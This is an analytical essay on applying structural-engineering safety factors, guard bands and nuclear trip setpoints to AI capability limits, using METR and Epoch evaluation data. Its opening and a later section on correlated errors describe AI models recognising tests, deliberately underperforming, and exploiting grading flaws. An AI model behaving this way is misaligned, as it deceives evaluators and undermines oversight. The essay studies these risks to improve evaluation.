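Unlike a steel specimen in a load test, an AI model can react to the test itself. Some models have written in their reasoning that a scenario looks like an evaluation, and in some experiments models behaved better when they appeared to recognise one. Other experiments have shown that models can score low on purpose, for example when their instructions imply that a high score would lead to restrictions.

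These experiments show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how large it is in an ordinary test. More test runs wouldn't help either. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task 60% of the time but deliberately fails in half of its test runs. A thousand runs would put its success rate at about 30%, with a 95% interval of about three percentage points either side.

Reading the model's reasoning offers some protection, and Anthropic gave METR access to it for Mythos 5.1. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it there. More capable models are probably better at telling tests from real use, and if so, the error would grow along with the danger.

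Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes exploit a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task. METR searches for such runs with software, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. This error leads to needless restriction. It is easier to catch than deliberate failure, because the trick appears in the record of the run, while a deliberate failure can look just like a lack of ability.

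### From a score to harm

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. Scores leave out who might misuse a system, whom they would target and how the harm would happen. Researchers try to fill this gap with human uplift trials, which measure how much more people achieve with a model's help, and with expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate quantities that nobody can measure.

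METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot trial that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, any differences in skill between the groups are due to chance. But the trial compared two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI, and it used only one task.

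Trials of dangerous skills are harder because novices seldom succeed with or without help. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a difficult laboratory procedure using web searches, and a model raises this to 10%. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with fifty in each group would probably miss it, so finding "no significant difference" in a small trial is weak evidence that a model is safe.

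For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied automated research across a whole company, examining internal data and interviewing staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main result that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's threshold of 2 is well inside that range. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 0.4, twice the figure assumed in the earlier example of the Berkeley rule. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative had more than one plausible interpretation, and Anthropic redacted most of it.

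Where no trial is possible, analysts rely on expert estimates. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods that also check the experts' calibration, meaning whether events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Anterola and colleagues would like to replace their own guesses with estimates made this way.

Some recent expert forecasts about AI have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Mowshowitz reports that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Two forecasters are a small sample, but both erred in the direction that leads to false clearance.

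Small errors in the estimated success rate of each step also compound when harm takes several steps. Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps. If five steps each succeed 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. That figure rises to 59% if the true rate for each step is 90%, and falls to 17% if it is 70%. Tests on the simulated network don't measure the first step, because they all start from the same point of entry.

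Even existing harm is hard to measure. The estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide draws on a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and security spending figures. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, about a thirtieth as much.

### What Epoch's interval covers

Epoch AI tries to get around the limits of single tests by combining many of them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Each benchmark has its own curve, which in a standard model of this kind is

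expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A computer estimates all of these together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* compares the method to item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. A model gets a high value if it does well on benchmarks that other capable models find hard.

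In November 2026, Epoch changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new method as a source of better-justified uncertainty estimates. A Bayesian model starts from a range of plausible values for every unknown, then gives more weight to the combinations that fit the observed scores. The probability that one AI model is more capable than another is the weighted share of combinations in which it is more capable. Bogaart and colleagues put this probability at 72% for GPT-6 Astra against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra against Claude Fable 5.1. If the differences are normally distributed, these probabilities correspond to leads of 0.6 and 2.3 standard deviations. The reliability index β also measures distance in standard deviations.

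The change of method moved the values of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, much less than the five-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 (174) and Astra (169). But the results still depend on technical choices. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies one, the treatment of perfect scores. The curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score would imply unlimited ability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower one. Using 99.9% instead of 99% puts the model's ability about 1.5 times as far above the benchmark's difficulty.

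Epoch's interval shows how precisely the available scores determine the index, provided that the curves are right. If testers prompted a model badly, or if it held back, its index value would be too low and the interval would not reflect the error. The index also doesn't directly measure what a model can do outside tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

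### Errors that more testing does not remove

Of the five sources of error, only sampling error reliably shrinks when testers do more of the same.

| Source of error | Size, where someone has measured it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks and runs | 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12 | More tasks of the same kind |
| Limited effort | Scores still rising at 100 million tokens | Larger budgets and better prompting |
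| Test ceiling | No upper bound from 38 hard tasks | Harder tasks with reliable human times |
| Different behaviour under test | No general figure | Evidence from real use or from inside the model |
| Step from score to harm | 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2 for the pace of AI progress, itself only a step towards harm | Comparison with real outcomes |

The remaining errors limit how far the total can fall. Suppose the horizon of Opus 4.6 were uncertain for only two reasons: the sampling error in its published interval and a shared error in the human times, typically a factor of 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, their standard deviations are about 0.64 and 0.83, which combine to 1.05. Four times as many tasks would halve the sampling error but reduce the total only to 0.89.

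The structural counterpart of these errors is model uncertainty. To estimate it, engineers load full-size beams until they fail and calculate for each one

θ = measured strength / predicted strength

The average of θ gives the bias and its coefficient of variation gives the scatter, as in the beam tests that Galambos used. Writers of structural codes then treat θ as another uncertain variable, called the model uncertainty factor, and set aside part of the safety margin to cover it. For AI, θ would be a model's behavior in real use divided by the behavior predicted from its test scores.

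### What would count as a full-scale test for AI?

One possible check is AI companies' own use of their models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their models perform in internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the real horizon at Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. θ would then be about 0.03 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Google, whereas the structural formulas described earlier were on average within 15% of the measured strength.

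A developer could correct for a large bias if it stayed constant, in this case by dividing by 33. But the gap has roughly tripled since June, according to Faisal. A correction worked out in June would have been wrong by a factor of about three in November.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while requests from colleagues are often vague and depend on context. METR found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when grading is automatic. The importance of this difference depends on the danger. An attacker who breaks into a computer knows at once that it worked, so hacking may be closer to METR's tasks than to office work. A developer who used a θ of 0.03 from office work to relax a limit on hacking ability could therefore give a false clearance.

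Epoch's Firefox experiment comes closer for cyberattacks, because it used real software without harming anyone. Researchers could extend it to dozens of programs. Before each test, they would use a model's benchmark scores to predict how often it will succeed, record the prediction, and then compare it with the result. These comparisons would give a bias and a scatter, as beam tests do. However, a sandbox has no defenders who notice an attack and respond.

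For automated research, METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest equivalent to a full-scale structural test. It covers one company at one time, and its result is uncertain by more than a factor of two. By contrast, engineers who break a beam in a laboratory can measure the load at which it failed with little doubt.

Engineers test single structural members and use mechanics to work out how a whole building will behave, instead of loading the building until it collapses. No one can run a full-scale test of biological weapons, and biologists have no comparable theory for estimating the chance of a working weapon from a novice's success at one laboratory procedure. Touzet and colleagues list validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk as work still to be done, so for now any factor for that step would have to come from judgement.

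## How could an AI limit be given partial safety factors?

A partial factor is defined for a particular limit state, so using one for AI means first deciding what counts as the load and what as the resistance. There are at least two ways to do this, and they require different data. The calculations below are illustrative and do not describe any developer's practice. Several of their inputs are assumptions.

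### What is the load, and what is the resistance?

One mapping treats a model's dangerous capability as the load and its safeguards as the resistance. A release fails when misusers can overcome the safeguards. This mapping is appealing because a developer could release a more capable model by strengthening its safeguards, as a designer can support a heavier floor with a stronger beam. The 2025 review of safety frameworks recommended that companies pair their limits in much this way.

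Load and resistance have to be in the same unit, however, so that one can be subtracted from the other. In a structure both are forces, but a score on a biology test and the strength of a misuse filter are not measured in the same unit. Effort might serve as a common unit. The resistance would be the hours a skilled tester needs to get past the safeguards, and the load would be the hours an attacker is willing to spend trying. Suppose the median is 200 hours for the safeguards and 10 hours for an attacker, and the natural logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 1. Then β is ln(200/10)/√2, or about 2.1, and a single attacker has about a 1 in 60 chance of getting through.

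With a thousand attackers, the most persistent would typically spend about 245 hours, so the safeguards would be more likely to fail than to hold. The relevant load is the largest one in the period, as with snow on a roof, but a successful attacker can also share the method with everyone else.

This version at least shows a developer what to measure. Hired testers can record how long each break takes, and logs of blocked attempts give some idea of how long attackers persist. But capability affects the load only indirectly, by making a break more rewarding, which attracts more determined people. Load and resistance also aren't independent, because a more capable model can help people look for weaknesses in its own safeguards, whereas heavy snow on a roof doesn't weaken the steel that supports it.

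The other mapping treats the measured score as the load and the dangerous level of capability as the resistance. Both are then on one scale, such as hours of task length, and the calculation includes the measurement errors. This mapping suits a capability threshold, but it can't show whether the safeguards are good enough. The example below uses it because evaluators have published data on at least one of the errors.

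### A dangerous level of 160 hours

Suppose that harm becomes unacceptable once a model's true time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This figure is an assumption. "True" here means the length of real task, of the dangerous kind, at which the model succeeds half the time. It differs from the measured horizon m because of two errors:

true horizon = m × A × B

A is the measurement error from testing on a limited number of tasks. B is the error in inferring real ability from a test score. We assume that A and B are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 1.

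The spread of A comes from the reported 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so the logarithm of A has a standard deviation of ln(55/8.5)/3.92, or 0.48. The example assumes a standard deviation of 0.50 for the logarithm of B, which means that real ability would be within a factor of 2.7 of the score 95% of the time. The combined standard deviation is √(0.48² + 0.50²), or 0.69.

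The model is beyond its limit when m × A × B exceeds 160, so the reliability index is

β = ln(160/m) / 0.69

If the developer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of false clearance, β must be at least 3.09. The total safety factor is then exp(3.09 × 0.69), or 8.4, and the highest permitted measurement is 160/8.4, or about 19 hours.

| Chance of false clearance | β | Total factor | Highest permitted measurement |
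|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 1.96 | 3.9 | 41 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 5.0 | 32 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 8.4 | 19 hours |
| 1 in 14,000 | 3.80 | 13.8 | 12 hours |

Each chance applies to a model that measures exactly at the limit. A model that measures lower has a smaller one.

The last row uses the European target for an ordinary building over fifty years, which is a target for collapse. A false clearance puts a model into use without the safeguards it needs, but someone still has to misuse the model successfully before there is a catastrophe. Codes set much lower targets for lasting damage short of collapse. Sørensen gives JCSS's one-year values for such damage as 1.3 to 2.3, depending on the cost of safety. At the middle value of 1.7, the developer could permit a measured horizon of about 50 hours. To defend any row of the table, a developer would therefore first have to explain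 what would keep a false clearance from leading to serious harm.

In May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had, so anyone using those tasks could have enforced the 12-hour limit but not the 19-hour one.

### One factor for each error

The sensitivity factors, α, divide the margin between the two errors. Each is the error's standard deviation, σ, divided by the combined standard deviation of 0.69, which gives 0.48/0.69 = 0.69 for measurement and 0.50/0.69 = 0.72 for the step to real ability. The partial factor for each error is exp(αβσ), which is about 2.8 for measurement and 3.1 for ability.

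To apply the factors, an evaluator multiplies a measured 19 hours by 2.76 to get 52 hours, a pessimistic reading of the test. Multiplying that by 3.06 gives 160 hours, the dangerous level, so the model only just passes. Rounding the factors to 2.8 and 3.1 would raise their product from 8.45 to 8.7 and lower the limit from 19 hours to 18, making it slightly more conservative.

With separate factors, an evaluator such as METR could revise the measurement factor when it adds tasks, while other groups studied how scores relate to real ability. But the sensitivity factors link the two, so a change to one factor requires a change to the other. If better tests halved the measurement error, its factor would fall from 2.8 to 1.4, and the factor for ability would have to rise from 3.1 to 4.0, even though nobody had learned anything new about ability. The total would still fall, from 8.4 to 5.5.

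The European codes avoid this by fixing the sensitivity factors in advance, and the same could work here. With sensitivity factors of 0.7 for measurement and 0.8 for ability, the partial factors are 2.8 and 3.4. The limit is then 17 hours instead of 19, but each group could revise its own partial factor without consulting the other. If the measurement error were halved, the fixed values would give a limit of 28 hours, close to the exact answer of 29.

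Published factors would also be easier to check than a general promise of caution. Anyone who knew the dangerous level, the limit and the accepted chance of false clearance could calculate the uncertainty the developer had assumed. For a dangerous level of 160 hours, a limit of 19 hours and an accepted chance of 1 in 1,000, that uncertainty is ln(160/19)/3.09, or 0.69. An outside evaluator with evidence of larger errors could then calculate how much too high the limit was.

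### Which research would raise the limit?

A strict limit delays a developer. If the longest horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, progress from 19 hours to 160 takes about eleven months. During that time, the developer would be holding back or restricting models that, by its own central estimate, were below the dangerous level, though better evidence would shorten the delay.

| Improvement | Total factor | Highest permitted measurement | Restriction starts later by |
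|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 19 hours | |
| Halve the measurement error | 5.5 | 29 hours | 2.2 months |
| Remove the measurement error completely | 4.7 | 34 hours | 3.1 months |
| Halve the error in the step to real ability | 5.3 | 30 hours | 2.4 months |
| Halve both | 2.9 | 55 hours | 5.5 months |

On these figures, the two kinds of research are about equally valuable. Part of the gain in measurement would only restore earlier precision. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says its error bars were historically about a factor of two in each direction and widened as models approached the test's ceiling. With the old error bars, the limit would be 24 hours.

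However, the comparison depends on the assumed standard deviation of 0.50, which the limited evidence suggests is too small. METR's note reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software tasks. Ability also varies within a single company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model). If both kinds of task took people equally long and b were 1 in METR's formula, the horizons would differ by a factor of 11. A gap that large would be rare if the standard deviation were 0.50.

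If the true value of B is 1.0, the limit falls to about 5 hours. Halving the measurement error raises it only to 7 hours, while reducing B back to 0.50 raises it to 19. In that case, a developer that wanted a looser limit would gain much more from checking its scores against real work than from writing more test tasks, but it would first need to measure B.

B could also be biased, which would call for a correction instead of a margin. Udinmwen reports that in OpenAI's study *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, which suggests a real horizon of between two and three hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a work week. If the agents were about as capable as Astra, their scores on METR's tasks would overstate their research ability more than tenfold.

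A tenfold correction would raise the limit from 19 hours to 190, which is above the dangerous level. Like the ratio θ from office work, B would be safe to use only for dangers that resemble the work it came from, so a developer considering several dangers would need several values of B.

### Why nobody needs to observe a disaster

Structural codes offer a good reply to a common objection to numerical limits for AI, that no one can know the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Code writers calculated safety factors rather than counting collapses. Galambos combined 41 beam tests with separate data on steel and loads to calculate the probability of a failure that nobody in the laboratory had seen. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a type of building has a 1 in 14,000 chance of failure, they would have needed to watch about 41,000 of them stand for fifty years without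 a failure.

The reply works because an unlikely failure can result from two errors that are each much more likely than the failure itself. In the AI example, the most probable way for a model at the limit to be dangerous is that the test understates its horizon by a factor of 2.8 and its real ability exceeds the corrected score by a factor of 3.1. Errors at least that large have chances of about 1 in 60 and 1 in 80, respectively. Evaluators could observe errors of that size in a few hundred comparisons, none of which would involve a disaster. To demonstrate the 1 in 1,000 chance of failure directly, they would need about 3,000 cleared models that all later proved harmless.

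The strongest reason to take the comparison with structural codes seriously is that partial safety factors let people work from errors they can measure instead of predictions of catastrophe that nobody can test. Even before anyone trusts its probabilities, the approach is useful for showing which error takes up most of the margin.

The argument depends on four conditions that steel beams meet better than AI models do. Someone must know where failure begins. The errors must be independent, or the analyst must know how they depend on each other. The assumed distributions must hold somewhat beyond the range of the data. The next case must resemble the ones that supplied the data. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the example depends on each.

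| Changed assumption | Highest permitted measurement | Chance of false clearance if the limit stays at 19 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous level between 40 and 640 hours, not exactly 160 | 7.5 hours | 1 in 65 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the two errors | 12 hours | 1 in 170 |
| Heavier tails | 6.8 hours | 1 in 190 |
| Standard deviation of 1.0 for the step to real ability | 5.2 hours | 1 in 37 |

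### No agreed point of failure

A beam fails visibly when the load exceeds its strength, whereas harm from an AI model probably becomes more likely gradually as its horizon grows, with no comparable event at 160 hours. The horizon at which the risk becomes unacceptable depends on who has access to the model, what the safeguards are and how much risk people will tolerate.

An analyst can treat a vague limit as one more uncertain quantity. Suppose specialists agreed only that the dangerous level was between 40 and 640 hours, with 95% confidence. The logarithm of that level would then have a standard deviation of 0.71, more than either of the other errors, and the operating limit would drop to 7.5 hours. Research into what makes a model dangerous would then be more valuable than any improvement in testing. But this treatment assumes that the specialists are uncertain about a fact. If they differ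 because some tolerate more risk than others, more research won't resolve the disagreement, and averaging their answers would present a political choice as a measurement.

If a developer followed Koessler and colleagues and used a risk threshold to help set its capability threshold, it would derive the 160 hours from a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to harm. Nobody has derived a time-horizon threshold this way.

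It is also unclear what a time horizon means for long tasks. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, but people who work on something for months usually collaborate. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or only someone who needs none. METR writes in its note that there is no right answer, because none of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person. The ambiguity is smaller at 160 hours, but it is already present.

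A horizon at 50% success may also be the wrong measure. The note points out that some tasks, where errors are serious and hard to spot, are worth giving to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need roughly 300 very diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. It had about 170 tasks in total when it introduced the method.

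### Errors that move together, and tails

The two errors in the example could easily be correlated. A model that holds back when it recognises a test would score too low on the benchmark, and it might also hold back in the trials that compare benchmark scores with real work, which would push both errors in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined standard deviation rises from 0.69 to 0.85, and the limit falls to 12 hours. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the limit would be 8 hours.

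Correlation also makes extra tests less valuable than they appear. Averaging two independent tests, each with an error of 0.48, reduces the error to 0.34. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, for example because both tests consist of short coding problems that a computer can grade, the average still has an error of 0.46. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They suggest tools that other industries already use, such as Bayesian networks, which map how each event changes the probability of the next. Using these tools requires an estimate of the dependence, which nobody yet has for these errors.

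Correlation between models can be useful, however. METR notes that models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, so its error bars for the difference between two models are somewhat smaller than those for either alone. A developer could use this by stating its limit relative to a model already in use, such as "no more than twice the horizon of last year's model". This would slightly reduce the measurement factor, but the developer would still have to show that the older model was safe.

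The lognormal curve was also chosen for convenience. The "heavier tails" in the table come from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation here but produces extreme errors more often. A modest set of data would hardly distinguish the two, as with the strength of materials. With the heavier tails, the limit falls from 19 hours to 6.8, and for a β of 3.8 it falls from 12 hours to less than one. A developer that wants numbers it can defend should therefore choose a modest target, such as 1 in 100, where the change of curve matters much less than the uncertainty about B.

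### No population to calibrate over

Code writers calibrate partial safety factors over a class of structures and can base their target on designs that have proved acceptable. Sørensen adds that experts can choose the reference design instead.

An AI developer could try this with models already in public use, reasoning that society has accepted them. The next table applies the 160-hour example to three such models, using the published intervals for the two Claude models and an assumed measurement error of 0.48 for GPT-6 Astra.

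| Model, and date of METR's result | Measured horizon | β | Chance that the true horizon exceeds 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 4.4 | 1 in 190,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.2 | 1 in 1,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | about 40 hours | 2.0 | 1 in 45 |

The American group of 1980 could match its targets to ordinary designs, which had indices between 2.5 and 3.0. Here the index fell by more than two units in a year, so there is no stable practice to match. An average of the three models would not describe any of them. If the latest model were the reference, the target would fall with every release and the limit would not restrain the technology.

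Experts could still name a reference, for example the most capable model they would be content to see released without special safeguards. This would be a judgement, but people could discuss it openly, and the calculation would apply it consistently to later models. Using a reference would also reduce the dependence on the 160 hours, because an error in that figure affects the reference and the new model alike. But a reference can't provide a typical AI model. The measurements of B would all come from past models, and the limit has to work for the next one.

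### Guard bands

Two established practices set limits for noisy instruments more simply than a structural code does. One comes from metrology, the science of measurement. A laboratory checking a product against its specification can set a guard band, a strip just inside the permitted range, and reject any product whose reading falls within it. In the resistor example from OIML, the permitted error was 0.20 ohms and the acceptance limit 0.18, so the guard band was 0.02 ohms wide.

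*LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, which accredits British laboratories, works through rules that accept an item only if the probability of false acceptance is below a stated maximum. One example uses a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty. With a single limit and normally distributed error, an item that only just passes then has a 2.3% chance of being outside the specification. An appendix covers the problem with rules that ignore measurement uncertainty, which is that an item reading exactly at the limit passes despite having about an even chance of being out of specification.

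On a logarithmic scale, the same guard band would put the AI limit at 160/exp(2 × 0.48), or about 62 hours. The Berkeley rule gives a similar limit because it uses 1.96 standard errors instead of 2. A developer could adopt the guard band immediately because it needs no sensitivity factors or calibration.

The 62-hour limit is higher than the 19-hour one partly because it accepts a 2.3% risk instead of 0.1%, and partly because it leaves out the error in inferring ability from a score. A guard band doesn't cover that error because a meter measures the specified property directly. If the error is 0.50, the real chance of false clearance at 62 hours is about 8%, more than three times the stated 2.3%.

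OIML's guide, also published as ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), limits its procedures to items with a single measurable property, defined well enough to have "an essentially unique true value", and a stated interval of permissible values. A resistor meets these conditions, and a model's score on a fixed set of tasks probably does too, but a model's danger and its ability to do months of work do not. Guard bands therefore suit a narrower claim, such as "this model's horizon on METR's tasks is below 62 hours".

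ISO/IEC also distinguishes a laboratory's need for confidence in each item from its need for an acceptable average over many items of the same kind. Discussions of AI tend to conflate the two. An acceptable average may be enough for a factory that makes a million resistors, but a developer that releases a few models a year, any of which could do serious harm, needs confidence in each one. This stricter aim also requires less data, because it doesn't depend on a population of similar models.

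Metrologists do use such a population where they have one. The resistor factory knows how its machine's output varies and takes this into account when it interprets a reading. The nearest equivalent for AI is the trend across earlier models. Suppose this trend led evaluators to expect a horizon of 40 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.50 on the logarithmic scale, and the new model measures 19 hours. Weighting the expectation and the measurement by their precision gives a best estimate of 27 hours, and the chance that the true horizon exceeds 160 hours rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 600. A low score is therefore less reassuring when it is surprising than when it was expected, which is sensible when the cause may be poor prompting or a model that held back.

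### Trip setpoints in nuclear plants

The other practice comes from nuclear power, where instruments automatically shut down a reactor when a reading such as pressure passes a preset value, the trip setpoint. ISA (2000), a society of automation engineers, describes how plants choose the setpoint. They start with a safety limit, which they must never exceed. They then use an accident analysis to find the analytical limit, the reading at which shutdown must begin to keep even the most severe accident within the safety limit. Finally, they place the setpoint below the analytical limit to allow for instrument error.

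Suppose the pressure in a vessel must never exceed 190 bar (the numbers are invented). In the worst accident analyzed, the pressure rises another 20 bar after a shutdown begins, so the analytical limit is 170 bar. If the instruments could be wrong by 4 bar, the setpoint is 166 bar.

The AI example has the same sequence. Unacceptable harm is the safety limit, the true horizon of 160 hours is the analytical limit, and the measured 19 hours is the setpoint. But the nuclear engineer derives the 170 bar from physics and a defined set of accidents, while the 160 hours is an assumption. Koessler and colleagues mention that American nuclear regulators are unusual in using risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate, the indirect use they recommend for AI. AI developers have so far put more work into measuring scores than into analysing which score matters.

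The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes an acceptable method in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*. When a commenter on the draft raised rounding errors in digital instruments, the NRC replied that the industry standard already requires engineers to address every source of uncertainty. Engineers usually combine independent random errors as in the AI example, then add any known bias. This gives the allowance a clear structure but requires a list of the sources of uncertainty. For a pressure sensor, these include heat, ageing and calibration, but nobody can be sure that a list for an AI test is complete.

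Even in this mature field, people have disagreed about how large the allowance should be. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to an earlier draft, NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), saying it was wrong to require a margin that left only a 2.5% chance of exceeding the analytical limit. In the AI example, a 2.5% chance corresponds to a limit of 41 hours, more than twice the limit for 1 in 1,000. This less strict standard is easier to defend for a reactor than it would be for an AI model, because plants have several independent instruments and further barriers behind them.

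Plants also had to learn how large their errors were. In another draft guide, NRC acknowledged that operating experience had shown that setpoints for safety instruments might allow plants to operate outside their specified limits. One cause was drift, a slow change in an instrument's readings between calibrations. Drift became a recognised safety issue largely because plants had to report it. NRC's *Issue 3* explains that strict rules required a report of each event, that the large number of reports drew attention to the problem, and that the duty to report gave operators some incentive to reduce drift or allow for it.

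Without settling the harder questions, AI developers could accept a similar duty to report each case in which a model could do more than its tests had implied. With a few dozen reports and a count of the models and tasks that produced no such surprise, evaluators could begin to replace the assumed 0.50 with a measured figure.

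## How large must the margin be when there are only a few tests?

A few dozen reports would give only a rough estimate of how far a model's real ability differs from its test scores, so the margin would need to be larger. Structural engineers have the same problem when they design a new product from a short series of load tests, and the European code specifies how much more they must subtract. Many AI tests, though, record only whether something happened, such as whether a model completed an attack. Those results need different statistics, and a record with no such events is often weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

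### Extra margin for unknown scatter

In an annex on design assisted by testing, BSI has the engineer test n specimens and calculate their mean, m, and standard deviation, s. The design strength is then

m − k × s

where k depends on the number of tests and on whether the engineer already knows the scatter from earlier ones.

| Number of tests | k, scatter known beforehand | k, scatter estimated from these tests |
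|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.44 | 11.40 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 7.85 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 6.36 |
| 10 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 3.64 |
| 30 | 3.13 | 3.44 |
| Unlimited | 3.04 | 3.04 |

The aim is a strength that the next specimen will fall below only about one time in a thousand. Two things make the next specimen hard to predict. Specimens vary, and the mean of a few tests is itself uncertain, which together multiply the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/n). For ten tests that adds only 5%. Most of the extra margin is there because s may be wrong. Four specimens can easily happen to be alike, and the engineer would then badly underestimate the scatter. Student's t distribution allows for this, and gives

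k = t × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the 0.1% point of the distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten tests t is 4.30 and k is 4.51, and for four tests t is 10.2 and k is 11.4. The formula matches the right-hand column to within 1% except in the last row, where BSI uses 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 instead of 3.09.

Suppose tests on a new concrete give a typical strength of 40 megapascals (MPa) and a scatter of 10%. With the lognormal version of the formula, the design strength is 29.5 MPa if those figures come from unlimited tests, 25.5 MPa if they come from ten, and only 12.8 MPa if they come from four. An engineer with four tests who took the scatter from experience instead could double it to 20% to be safe and still use 20 MPa. BSI therefore recommends a cautious estimate of the scatter from earlier work over an estimate from the new tests alone. It leaves engineers to judge which earlier tests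 are comparable.

Salehi (2019), in *Analysis of partial safety factor method based on reliability analysis*, argues that ten tests are enough, because the partial factor for a material changes by at most about 6% after that, and that further tests waste money. That result depends on Salehi's formula, which bounds each quantile with 75% confidence. With BSI's values of k, the factor for a material with 30% scatter would fall from 2.2 at ten tests to 1.5 with unlimited tests. A stable factor also doesn't show the full benefit of more tests, which raise both the characteristic strength and the design strength.

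The same table can show what a developer would gain by comparing test scores with real work. In the earlier example, a true time horizon of 160 hours was dangerous, and the error in inferring real ability from a score had an assumed standard deviation of 0.50 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a developer had measured this figure, found no bias, and could ignore all other errors.

| Comparisons behind the 0.50 | Safety factor for a 1 in 1,000 chance of false clearance | Highest permitted measurement |
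|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | half an hour |
| 10 | 9.5 | 17 hours |
| 30 | 5.6 | 29 hours |
| Unlimited | 4.7 | 34 hours |

Going from four comparisons to ten matters far more than anything the developer could do afterwards. But ten tasks that one model attempted in one company may share an error, in which case they would provide little more information than one comparison.

Pooling different kinds of cases gives more data but can hide real differences between them. Salehi compared a German design formula with 129 tests on masonry walls and found that model uncertainty required a factor of 1.21. The factor was 0.99 for clay brick alone and 1.28 for aerated concrete, so the pooled factor was stricter than necessary for clay brick and too lenient for aerated concrete. A developer that pooled comparisons from hacking, research and biology would run the same risk and would have less data for detecting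 such differences.

### What a clean record proves

Pass/fail results need no assumption about the shape of a curve. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator can rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

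The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. If x failures occur, the exact bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the p that solves

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to x

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, all clean |
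|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 14,000, the European target for ordinary buildings | about 42,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

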